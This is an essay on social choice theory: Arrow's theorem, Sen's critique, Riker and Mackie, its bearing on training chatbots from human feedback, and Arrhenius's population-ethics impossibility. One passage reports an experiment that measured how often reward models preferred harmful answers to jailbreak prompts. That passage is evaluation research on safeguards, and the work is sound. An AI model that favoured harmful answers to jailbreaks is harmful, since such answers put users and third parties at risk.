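Rankings leave out how strongly each person feels and how one person's gains compare with another's. Sen (1999) argues in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that the lack of this information makes Arrow's problem impossible to solve. For example, suppose the same five people rate A and B from 0 to 10, and a point means the same for everybody.

| | Each of the three | Each of the two | Total |
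|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 47 |

The three barely care which option wins, and the two care a great deal, so B seems the better choice. Suppose instead that the three give A 10 and B 0, while the two give B 10 and A 9. Then A wins 48 to 20. Each person ranks A and B the same way in both cases, so a rule that meets Arrow's conditions must give the same group ranking of A and B in both. Anyone who thinks strength of feeling matters will find that ranking wrong in one of the cases.

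Adding up the ratings meets all five conditions, once we restate them for ratings. It works for any ratings. The totals always form a ranking, and if everybody rates A above B then A has the higher total. The comparison of A and B depends only on the ratings of A and B, and nobody is a dictator. (The same choice about what to record faces developers who train AI systems on many people's judgments.)

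Arrow knew about this option but thought that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". Many economists agreed at the time. Lionel Robbins had written in 1938 that "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

Sen proved in 1970 that recording how strongly people feel doesn't avoid Arrow's result if one person's strength of feeling can't be compared with another's. If nobody can say how one person's points compare with another's, the three could just as well use a scale that goes up to 1,000 and give A 1,000 and B 900. Their preferences are the same as before, but A now wins by 3,000 to 2,720. A rule that must give the same answer whichever scale each person uses therefore can't use the totals.

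Comparisons between people can help even without a measure of strength. One such rule, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, selects the option under which the worst-off person does best. The worst-off people have 0 under A and 9 under B, so the rule selects B. Applying it requires only knowing who would be worse off than whom.

Information about who is poor is also missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two cases. In one, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the proposal is to move some money from Peter to Paul. In the other, Paul is rich and Peter is poor, and the proposal is the same. Each wants more money, so Paul is in favour and Peter against in both cases. Independence alone would allow a group ranking to favour the transfer when Paul is poor and not when he is rich. But Arrow's conditions together require a rule to treat every pair of options alike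 if people's preferences follow the same pattern, as D'Antoni's proof shows for rankings without ties. The rule therefore can't take account of who is poor.

### Whether the comparisons can be justified

Some comparisons of welfare between people are hard to deny. Sen's example is that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We can believe this without an exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other people's suffering.

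A rough rate is often enough. In the example with totals of 30 and 47, suppose one point from the two people is worth w points from the three. Then B's total is 27 + 20w and A's is 30, so B wins if w is more than 0.15. Someone who thought the two exaggerated fivefold could still choose B. But if the three had each given B 4 instead of 9, B would win only if w was more than 0.9, and few people would trust their estimate of w to be that precise.

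Sen also argues that comparisons can be about income, health, or what a person is able to do with their life, rather than feelings. Self-reports can be a poor guide because people get used to hardship. In a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, widows hardly ever reported being in poor health, while widowers often complained of it. Adding up these reports would have favoured the men.

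Sen concedes in a footnote that if interpersonal comparisons are only opinions or value judgments, combining different people's opinions looks like a social choice problem itself. In that case, the theorem has only moved the difficulty to the comparisons. Sen thinks the situation is different if comparisons have a factual basis, for example if some people are objectively more miserable than others. This seems right, but most actual comparisons mix facts and values. Doctors can establish that one patient is in more danger than another, but how long that danger justifies making someone else wait is partly a matter of values.

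We could also meet the restated conditions by ranking options by their median rating, the middle one of the five, instead of their total. A's ratings are 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, so its median is 10, while B's median is 9. A wins, although B's total is much higher. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even with full comparisons, the available rules remain insensitive to a range of questions about distribution.

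The median has the advantage of needing only ordered grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", not numbers that people can add. But people must use the grades in the same way. If their standards for "good" may differ greatly, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that the theorem did not cover grading.

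Elections pose a further problem, because voters can exaggerate. If everybody in the example gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to the other option, the totals are 30 for A and 20 for B, which is the three-to-two vote multiplied by ten. So Sen's answer works best for a body such as a health ministry that compares people's needs using its own evidence. It is less clear that a ballot would capture the extra information.

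### Limiting the rankings

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to drop the requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings. In 1948, before Arrow's book, the economist Duncan Black studied cases where the options lie along a line, such as the temperature of a shared office. Each person has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

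Black proved that with an odd number of people, majority voting on each pair then always gives a ranking. The winner is the median person's favourite, which has as many other people's favourites on one side as on the other. If somebody proposes a warmer temperature, the median person and everybody whose favourite is cooler than the median vote against it, and they are a majority. A cooler proposal loses in the same way.

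Condorcet's example can't arise in this way. With three options along a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. But Bob ranks A last, Cat ranks B last and Ann ranks C last, so no option could be in the middle.

How much this helps depends on what people disagree about. Sen points out that majority voting is especially prone to cycles when each person wants the largest possible share of something. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat divide twelve slices of cake by majority vote.

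| Proposal | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Ann and Cat prefer Y to X, Bob and Cat prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Bob prefer X to Z. These preferences are ordinary, and much of politics is about who gets what. Real electorates are also never perfectly single-peaked, although the assumption may be a reasonable approximation. Some evidence suggests that discussion brings people closer to it.

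### Riker and Mackie

William Riker used the theorem to attack what he called populist democracy, meaning any theory that relies on a systematic link between what citizens want and what the government does. He recommended a "liberalist" view instead, in which voting only has to remove officials from time to time. Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*, replies that Riker's "populism" is what almost everyone means by democracy.

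Riker's case rests partly on the fact that reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots. In one of Mackie's examples, 51 voters rank ABC, 35 rank CBA and 14 rank BCA. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so Condorcet's method elects A. The Borda count elects B, with 114 points to A's 102, because 49 voters put A last. If the winner depends on the method, it is hard to say which one the people wanted. Cycles and tactical voting make this worse, since the result may then depend more on who set the agenda than on what voters prefer.

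Mackie had led a forestry workers' cooperative and worked as a lobbyist before studying political science, and found that these models bore no relation to that experience. Mackie replies that different methods usually choose the same winner in practice. Mackie also examined every serious claim that a cycle had occurred in real politics, including Riker's argument that manipulation of this kind led to the American Civil War, and concluded that almost all of them were wrong. On the theoretical side, Mackie blames the theorem on economists' dogma that nobody can compare people's welfare. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended*, considers Mackie much stronger on the evidence than on why Riker is wrong in theory.

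Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that majority cycles can refute a populist principle of legitimacy even if they are rare. Some populists hold that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other possible result. Ingham imagines an election with honest campaigns, well-informed voters and decent candidates, in which the majority preferences happen to form a cycle. Whoever wins, a majority would have preferred somebody else, so on this principle no result could be legitimate, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The principle is supposed to hold in every case, so even an unlikely one can refute it.

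Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. If four people rank four candidates ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then three-quarters of them prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

The populist could instead define the will of the people by the Borda count, which always produces a ranking. Ingham replies that this definition strays too far from the ordinary idea. In the earlier example, the people would have gone from preferring B to preferring A without anybody changing how they rank the two. This is a stronger argument for independence than Arrow's, but it assumes that the popular will depends only on rankings. If it also depends on how strongly people feel, then the two voters who moved A up from last place may have changed their minds in a way that matters. Ingham accepts that anybody who thinks the popular will depends on more than rankings can reject the argument.

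Ingham's argument seems to succeed against the principle that every legitimate result must express the popular will. Riker's conclusion is much broader, and Arrow's theorem doesn't support it. The theorem shows that no rule based on rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions for every possible set of rankings. Most elections could still have a clear popular preference, just as a person who sometimes can't decide can still have preferences.

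Some people have gone further and taken Arrow's theorem as an argument for dictatorship. Mackie recalls asking an expert on China about the student democracy movement there and being told that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, so China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. But one of Arrow's five conditions is that there be no dictator, and a dictator meets the other four only by ignoring what everybody else wants.

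## Arrow's theorem and training on human feedback

Chatbots learn part of their behaviour from people's judgments, and those people disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). People see two answers to a question and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to give every answer a number, so that the numbers predict people's choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

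Most reward models link rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e<sup>a</sup>/(e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>). This probability depends only on the difference a − b. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

The reward model is fitted without a record of who made which choice. If 73% of the labellers always prefer the short answer and 27% always prefer the long one, the fitted rewards are the same as if every labeller chose the short one 73% of the time. Because rewards are numbers, fitting them combines many people's preferences into a single ranking of answers, and Arrow's theorem is about methods that do this.

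### Mishra's argument

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes that no democratic process can use this method to align an AI system with everybody. The argument has three premises:

1. Training on many people's feedback is a voting rule in Arrow's sense. It takes each person's ranking of the possible answers and returns one ranking.
2. A democratic version of this rule should meet Arrow's conditions.
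3. With three or more answers, no rule meets them all.

The third premise is Arrow's theorem, which is proven, so the argument depends on the other two. Mishra often concludes that there is no "unique" voting rule, but Arrow's theorem shows that no rule at all meets the conditions.

Mishra adds a theorem by Sen about individual rights. If at least two people each have a private matter that their own preference should decide, no procedure can respect these rights, work for every possible set of preferences, and always avoid choosing an option when everyone prefers another. Mishra illustrates this with three statements about a political party, but the rankings in the example don't conflict, because one of the statements meets every requirement.

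A different example does produce the conflict. A chatbot can tell crude jokes only in Ann's chats, only in Bob's chats, or in neither. Ann hates the jokes and would most like nobody to hear them, but she would rather hear them herself than let Bob enjoy them. Bob loves the jokes, but he would most like Ann to hear them, so that she loosens up, and his last choice is no jokes at all. Each person's chats are their own business, so Ann's preference makes no jokes beat jokes for Ann, and Bob's makes jokes for Bob beat no jokes. But both prefer jokes for Ann to jokes for Bob, so every option loses to another.

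Mishra infers that a system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends building systems for narrower groups.

### Whether a reward model is a voting rule

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two settings.

| | Election | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | Every possible answer to every possible question |
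| People | A fixed set of voters | A group of labellers, who may not represent the users |
| Input | Often a full ranking from each voter | A few comparisons from each labeller |
| Result | One or more winners | A score for any answer, including answers nobody has compared |

So the first premise is only roughly true. The differences don't obviously help, though, because a rule given a few comparisons has less information than one given full rankings.

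*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules for making collective choices from a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues. If issues have three or more possible outcomes, an impossibility theorem like Arrow's still holds, with its conditions restated in terms of probability. If every issue has only two outcomes, majority voting on a large enough sample comes close to the best possible agreement with the whole population.

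Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to choices between two options. This exception covers reward models trained on comparisons of two answers if we only want the system to agree with people's choices as often as possible. But three answers to the same question give three linked comparisons, and majorities can still form a cycle among them.

The need to score answers that no one has compared matters more. Dai and Fleisig split the task into generalizing from the answers people have compared and combining the views of people who disagree, and say that research has focused almost entirely on generalizing. They also warn against naively reading Arrow's theorem as showing that direct public input is untenable, because which conditions are desirable depends on the decision.

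### Independence has already gone

Ordinary reward models don't meet Arrow's second requirement on Mishra's list, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. The theorem assumes unlimited data, labellers who compare every pair of answers equally often, and a model that can give any answer any reward.

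If an answer won more often than the model predicted, raising its reward would improve the fit. So at the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more actual wins in total. The rewards therefore rank answers by total wins, which is the Borda count.

The Borda example in the previous section shows the effect. Three people rank the answers ABC and two rank them BCA. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

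| Comparison | Labellers who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, as the theorem requires. But the model wrongly predicts that B beats A, so the chatbot will learn to prefer B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern, with colours instead of answers, as an argument against current training.

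Without C in the data, A would have won, so the method escapes Arrow's theorem in the most familiar way, by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. It always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, at least under the assumptions of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Mishra's second premise is therefore not something developers have tried and failed to achieve, and the useful question is what they lose by giving up independence.

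One loss is that the result depends on which answers developers include. Suppose C is a copy of B with a small mistake in it. Everybody will rank C just below B, which gives the rankings above, so adding C to the comparisons makes B win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the faults that training inherits from the Borda count. Voters can at least see who is standing in an election, but chatbot users never see which answers labellers compared.

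### What comparisons leave out

Other problems would remain under any rule that only counts comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes the chatbot 1 unit less useful to each of the 80% who are well off and 20 units more useful to each of the other 20%. Including it adds 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

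Sen's diagnosis applies here too, since the comparisons don't record how much each answer matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average usefulness from such comparisons, however many there are. They also show that the learned ranking does match average usefulness if people's disagreements act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. That condition may roughly hold for questions about style, but it is false for the Pell Grant example.

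They also ran an experiment in which the labellers disagreed because their instructions differed. In a public dataset of comparisons, some had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The team trained reward models on each set of choices and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with labellers about helpfulness |
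|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious model | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model learns a spread of possible rewards for each answer and scores the answer by the low end. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide spread, so it scores poorly. This method recovers some of the information lost in pooling, without data on which instruction each labeller followed. It lowers agreement on helpfulness by about two points.

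### Eckersley's remark

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggested that Arrow's theorem might not trouble AI at all. On Eckersley's account it results from two constraints, that nobody can compare different people's preferences and that the rule must not reward lying, and these "may not apply to AI systems". (Eckersley thought that other impossibility theorems, about the value of different populations, do apply, even to systems that learn from feedback.)

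Neither constraint is strictly one of Arrow's conditions, but the first explains why his rules use only rankings, and the second is the best reason to require independence.

Eckersley is right that nothing about AI forces developers to accept the first constraint. They can ask people to rate answers or to say how much an answer matters. Developers reintroduce the constraint when they use pairwise comparisons because they are convenient. Ratings would still leave Sen's problem of comparing one person's scale with another's.

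The second constraint is harder to dismiss. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the result is a score rather than a winner. That seems right for paid labellers, who each see a small part of the data and have little reason to lie. It would be less true if a company invited the public to shape its chatbot's answers on abortion or immigration, since organized groups would have a reason to misreport and enough members to affect the result.

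### Why the training works anyway

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why chatbots trained in this way are useful and very popular even though the method breaks many of the standard conditions for voting rules.

They reply that usually only one person labels each pair of answers. The winner of each comparison then gets the only vote, so an answer's total wins equal the number of answers it beat. An answer that wins every majority contest, if there is one, therefore has the highest total, and the reward model always ranks it first.

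But the "majority" here is a single person. Suppose that for each pair of answers in the table above, one of the five people, chosen at random, supplies the label. A beats both other answers 36% of the time, B does 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the other 24%. So B is still the most likely winner, although most people prefer A. The theorem is correct, but it is about agreement with the labels, not with the population. Real reward models also learn from many similar questions, so the single labels probably average out to something like the pooled percentages again.

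Xiao and colleagues propose a practical method that avoids this. Several people label each pair, and the developers replace their labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Here A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. In a cycle like Ann, Bob and Cat's, the three answers tie.

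How often cycles occur is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with just three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But a cycle among bad answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that cycles also depend on how much detail the reward model's features capture. A reward model turns each answer into a list of features before scoring it, so two answers with the same features get the same reward. They split the model's error into one part caused by missing detail and another caused by preferences that no set of rewards could fit. More detail reduces the first part but tends to raise the second, because it exposes more cycles. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total error was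 often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Cycles probably don't explain this last finding. If three answers beat each other in a cycle, each by two to one, a model that can't distinguish two of them does best by predicting 50% for every pair, and so does a model that can distinguish all three. The total error is the same, though it is classified differently. More generally, a perfectly fitted model can't do worse with more detail, since it could ignore the extra detail. So if an intermediate level of detail works best, the cause is probably imperfect fitting.

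Another explanation is that the standard voting conditions don't measure how useful the result is to users. Researchers can measure this with distortion, which is how far average usefulness falls below the best possible. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applied this measure to systems that must stay close to a starting model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that training on feedback can come close to the best average if the compared answers are typical of the starting model's output. If they are not, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is probably the most reassuring result for current practice, but it concerns the average over all users, so a small group could still suffer a serious loss.

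### Better rules

Conitzer and colleagues draw the constructive lesson from Arrow's theorem. A rule that uses only rankings and avoids dictators, oligarchies and vetoes has to weaken independence, and many rules do. Their example has 23 people:

| People | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ABC | ACB | BCA | CAB | CBA |

Each of the three answers wins under a different established voting rule. C wins the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so the ranked pairs method drops the narrowest one (A over B), and B wins.

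Without the independence condition, the difficulty is that too many voting rules satisfy the remaining conditions. Mishra's word "unique" fits this problem, and so does one of Mishra's recommendations, that developers should publish the voting rule they use. At present, the choice of rule is mostly a side effect of using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, looked for better rules in a setting closer to real reward models. Each answer has a list of features, each person gives every feature a weight, and the reward model has to do the same. This restricts everybody's rankings, but it creates a new problem rather than helping as single-peaked preferences do. The Bradley–Terry method, and any similar method that minimizes a convex measure of error, can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A. These methods can also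 fail to find a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when one exists.

Replacing labels with the majority's choice, as Xiao and colleagues propose, fixes only the second fault in this setting. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majorities can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences here. They construct a rule that fixes both faults, a version of the Copeland rule restricted to rankings consistent with every unanimous preference.

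It is surprising that a model can overrule everybody. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with a single labeller. Suppose the labeller scores answers as half their detail plus their politeness, and compares three answers:

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Labeller's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

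The combined size of the reward model's two weights is limited. Nearly all the large differences are in detail, so the best fit puts almost all the weight there. The model then ranks C below B, although the only person it learned from prefers C. With several labellers, disagreement also limits the weights, because large reward differences increase the training loss whenever someone prefers the lower-scored answer.

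Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. This suits constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a list of principles. An answer can then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. More flexible reward models don't remove this fault, because some set of comparisons still produces it for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with limited weights.

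These are worst cases, and they get larger as the model grows. The proof uses 8 answers for a polynomial reward of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10, so it gives little idea of how often a large reward model goes against a unanimous preference. A more useful result is that a simple weighted reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every kind of difference equally and all the differences are the same size, though it can still go against majorities. Developers control which answers they compare, so they could aim for such data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a training algorithm that broke both conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry method on artificial and real preferences.

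### Starting from people's welfare

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate each person's preferences separately instead of pooling the labels. They describe a system by how much more of each feature it delivers than a random choice between answers would. If a chatbot delivers 0.2 more detail and 0.1 less politeness, someone who values detail at 3 and politeness at 1 gains (3 × 0.2) − (1 × 0.1) = 0.5.

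Because each person's gain is a weighted sum, finding the system with the greatest total welfare is a standard optimization problem. Developers can add constraints, such as a limit on how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the method to people's real preferences about how to allocate kidneys and donated food, and about chatbot answers and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save).

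The reward model uses strength of preference, which the rules covered by Arrow's theorem ignore. It assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so it infers strength from consistency. If someone prefers A to B nine times out of ten, the model assigns a difference of 2.2 between their scores, compared with 0.4 for someone who does so six times out of ten. A person who cares a great deal but chooses inconsistently because the choice is difficult will count for too little.

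People could also exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by lying if the system follows a majority vote on each choice between two answers, or if it does what a randomly selected person would want. But this holds because these rules ignore how strongly people feel. Using strength of feeling rewards exaggeration, so Eckersley's two constraints are hard to drop together.

Majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This approach can follow all three majorities without contradiction, but their effects can cancel out. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. Ann gains 1 from A over B and 1 from B over C, but loses 2 from C over A, so her total is zero. The same is true for Bob and Cat. A system that picks answers at random has the same effect on everybody, and ordinary rewards produce such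 a system when they are all equal.

Randomness can also be deliberate. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question, varying the answer or listing several in one reply may be fairer than giving everyone the same one. *Jackpot!* recommends a "maximal lottery", which gives each answer a probability such that no other answer would beat the lottery in a majority vote. For the five people above, this lottery always gives A, and for Ann, Bob and Cat it gives each answer a third of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for probabilities in proportion to the groups in the population, which would mean A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. Random answers make sense for a question about the best kind of holiday, but not for whether to explain how to make a nerve agent.

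### One system, many people

Arrow's theorem does limit a system that serves many people. Developers who have only people's rankings can't guarantee, for every possible set of preferences, that the system's choice between two answers will depend only on how people compare those two. To guarantee that, they would have to give up something more important, such as respect for unanimous preferences. Better data or a larger model won't remove this limit.

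But a chatbot doesn't need a single ranking for everybody. It ranks answers to a particular prompt, and the prompt can include who is asking and what they want. A lawyer and a child can ask the same question and get different answers, without either one's preferences overriding the other's.

This is also the natural way to deal with Sen's theorem. If Ann and Bob each control their own settings, Ann gets no jokes and Bob gets them. Both would have preferred the reverse, so the outcome violates the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. But they agree only because each cares about what happens in the other's chats, and it is hard to see why a developer should act on that. Mishra's conclusion that the system must be misaligned with every user depends on counting these preferences about each other's chats.

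Separate settings don't help when an answer affects other people, as with requests for help with a weapon or a smear campaign. In those cases the developers need one policy, and some people will dislike it. They can choose it by a voting rule that everyone can inspect, though the result will depend on the rule.

The result will also depend on who votes. Mishra assumes for the sake of argument that labellers represent the users, but notes that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because their labour was cheap. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing labellers with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, which no impossibility theorem rules out.

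## Leaving some options unranked when principles conflict

A chatbot can answer a lawyer and a child differently, but some decisions have one outcome for everybody, and the moral principles that apply to them may conflict. Eckersley proposes keeping all the principles and dropping the assumption that any two options can be ranked, much as Thornley's agents leave lives of different lengths unranked. He developed this proposal for theorems about decisions that affect how many people will exist.

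### A cycle of four populations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to an unwelcome result of ranking populations by total welfare. For any population of very happy people, some much larger population counts as better because its total welfare is greater, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Refusing to add up welfare is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, as the Mere Addition Paradox shows. Adding a great many people with poor but worthwhile lives to a very happy population, without affecting anyone else, does not seem to make things worse. Then giving everyone the same welfare, slightly above the new average, seems to be an improvement. Yet the result is a large population with lives barely worth living.

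Some people reject the first step because it introduces inequality, and Parfit had doubts about it too. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, used a step that is harder to reject, in which the original people also become better off. One of his theorems states that no ranking of populations meets the following four conditions, which compare populations that differ only in size and welfare:

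- **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition.** Adding people with lives worth living, while making everybody else better off, does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any number of well-off people, any lower level of welfare, and any level in between. There is some number of people at the lower level, perhaps a huge one, for which it would be at least as good to put everybody at the level in between.
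- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everybody in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anybody's in the other, then that population is better.

Inequality Aversion is weaker than its name suggests. Even someone who thinks one person's loss is justified only if a hundred people each gain as much can accept it, because the number of badly off people can be as large as necessary.

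In an invented example, a welfare of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Population | Members | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| B | 1 million at 101, 199 million at 1 | 300 million |
| C | 200 million at 2 | 400 million |
| D | 200 million at 3 | 600 million |

Suppose that Quality holds for A, and that 199 million people are enough for Inequality Aversion. (If not, a larger number will do.) The proof, in the short form given by Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, goes round in a circle:

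1. B is at least as good as A, by Dominance Addition.
2. C is at least as good as B, by Inequality Aversion.
3. D is better than C, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. A is at least as good as D, by Quality.

The first three lines together make D better than A, which contradicts the fourth.

### Leaving links unsettled

Eckersley's first proposal is to use a partial order, in which one option can be better than another, worse, equally good, or unranked against it. If A and D are unranked, the order doesn't fully satisfy Quality, but it doesn't contradict it outright. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction".

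At least two links in the cycle must stay unsettled. If only the link between A and D is unsettled, then B is still at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and D better than C. Because a partial order is transitive, D is better than A, which contradicts Quality. The same happens with any other single link, because the remaining links imply the opposite ranking to the one its principle requires.

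Leaving two links of the cycle unranked is enough to avoid the contradiction. If an agent leaves A unranked against both B and D, it can't rank A against C either. D is better than C, so if C were at least as good as A, D would be better than A. C is at least as good as B, so if A were at least as good as C, A would be at least as good as B. In general, two unranked links split the cycle into two chains, and the agent can't rank anything in one chain against anything in the other. With four populations, this leaves three or four of the six pairs unranked. Arrhenius had considered the more drastic idea that moral theory gives no guidance on such cycles at all.

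### Whether complete rankings were to blame

No ranking, complete or partial, can meet all the principles as written, because Thomas's theorem assumes only that the relation "at least as good as" is transitive and that every population is at least as good as itself. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, proved a related theorem that explicitly allows for populations that can't be compared.

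Eckersley's proposal therefore weakens at least two of the principles, from "at least as good" to "not worse", as well as dropping completeness. The two phrases mean the same thing in a complete ranking and differ only when some pairs are unranked.

Weakening Dominance Addition in this way changes little, since Arrhenius usually requires only that the larger population not be worse. Someone who believes that extra people with good lives do no harm can still accept the weaker version. But Thomas points out that the theorem still holds. If A is at least as good as D, D is better than C, and C is at least as good as B, then A is better than B, which contradicts even the weaker Dominance Addition. Avoiding the theorem therefore requires weakening one of the other three principles as well.

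The conflict therefore remains even when rankings can be incomplete. It is real for people who accept the other three principles at full strength, and leaving some pairs unranked is an honest way to record it.

Better information about welfare would not help either. Comparing welfare between people is the usual way to avoid Arrow's theorem, but Arrhenius notes that it leads to this new one, because principles like Inequality Aversion make no sense without such comparisons. His 1999 theorem doesn't require welfare to be measured in numbers, only that some lives can be ordered from worse to better.

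### Probabilities instead of gaps

Eckersley's second proposal gives a probability to every complete ranking of the options, so a system might assign a 70% probability to A being better than B. These probabilities could come from training on many people's judgments.

Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles. The probabilities that each principle is broken therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. By the same reasoning, in a cycle of n steps, some principle is broken with probability at least 1/n.

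An agent can reach this minimum exactly by giving a probability of 25% to each of four rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Principle it breaks |
|---|---|
| D, C, B, A | Quality |
| C, B, A, D | Egalitarian Dominance |
| B, A, D, C | Inequality Aversion |
| A, D, C, B | Dominance Addition |

Each principle now holds with a probability of 75%. But an agent that always prefers whichever of two options is more likely to be better will swap A for B, B for C, C for D, and D for A, and be 75% sure each time. The four voters' rankings of four candidates produced the same cycle. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as choosing at random among the options that are likely enough to be best, or asking a person unless one option is clearly ahead.

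The minimum of 1/4 isn't a good measure of how uncertain morality is. It gives Egalitarian Dominance the same chance of being broken as the other principles, and anyone certain of that principle must give at least one of the other three at least a 1/3 chance of being broken. The minimum also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) uses nearly the same populations but goes from B to D in one step, because D has a higher total, a higher average and more equality. This cycle has three links, so its minimum is 1/3. A version with a hundred small steps would have a minimum of 1%, although the conflict would be just as hard to resolve.

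### Where the gaps should go

There should be some reason to leave a particular pair unranked besides removing a contradiction. Parfit (2016) tried to provide one in *Can we avoid the repugnant conclusion?* He thought that Einstein and Bach could not be precisely equal as geniuses, and that two populations may similarly be only "imprecisely equally good" when values such as the quality of the best things in life and the total amount of welfare conflict.

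Parfit applied this to a version of the paradox with many small steps. A population at welfare level 100 becomes one with the original people at 101 and a second group at 95, then one with everybody at 99, and so on down to lives barely worth living. He suggested leaving each levelling step unranked. None of these steps is then a change for the worse, but the happy population at the start can still be better than the enormous one at the end. This is consistent with Eckersley's first result, because all the unranked steps can belong to one principle, Inequality Aversion, if the argument uses it many times.

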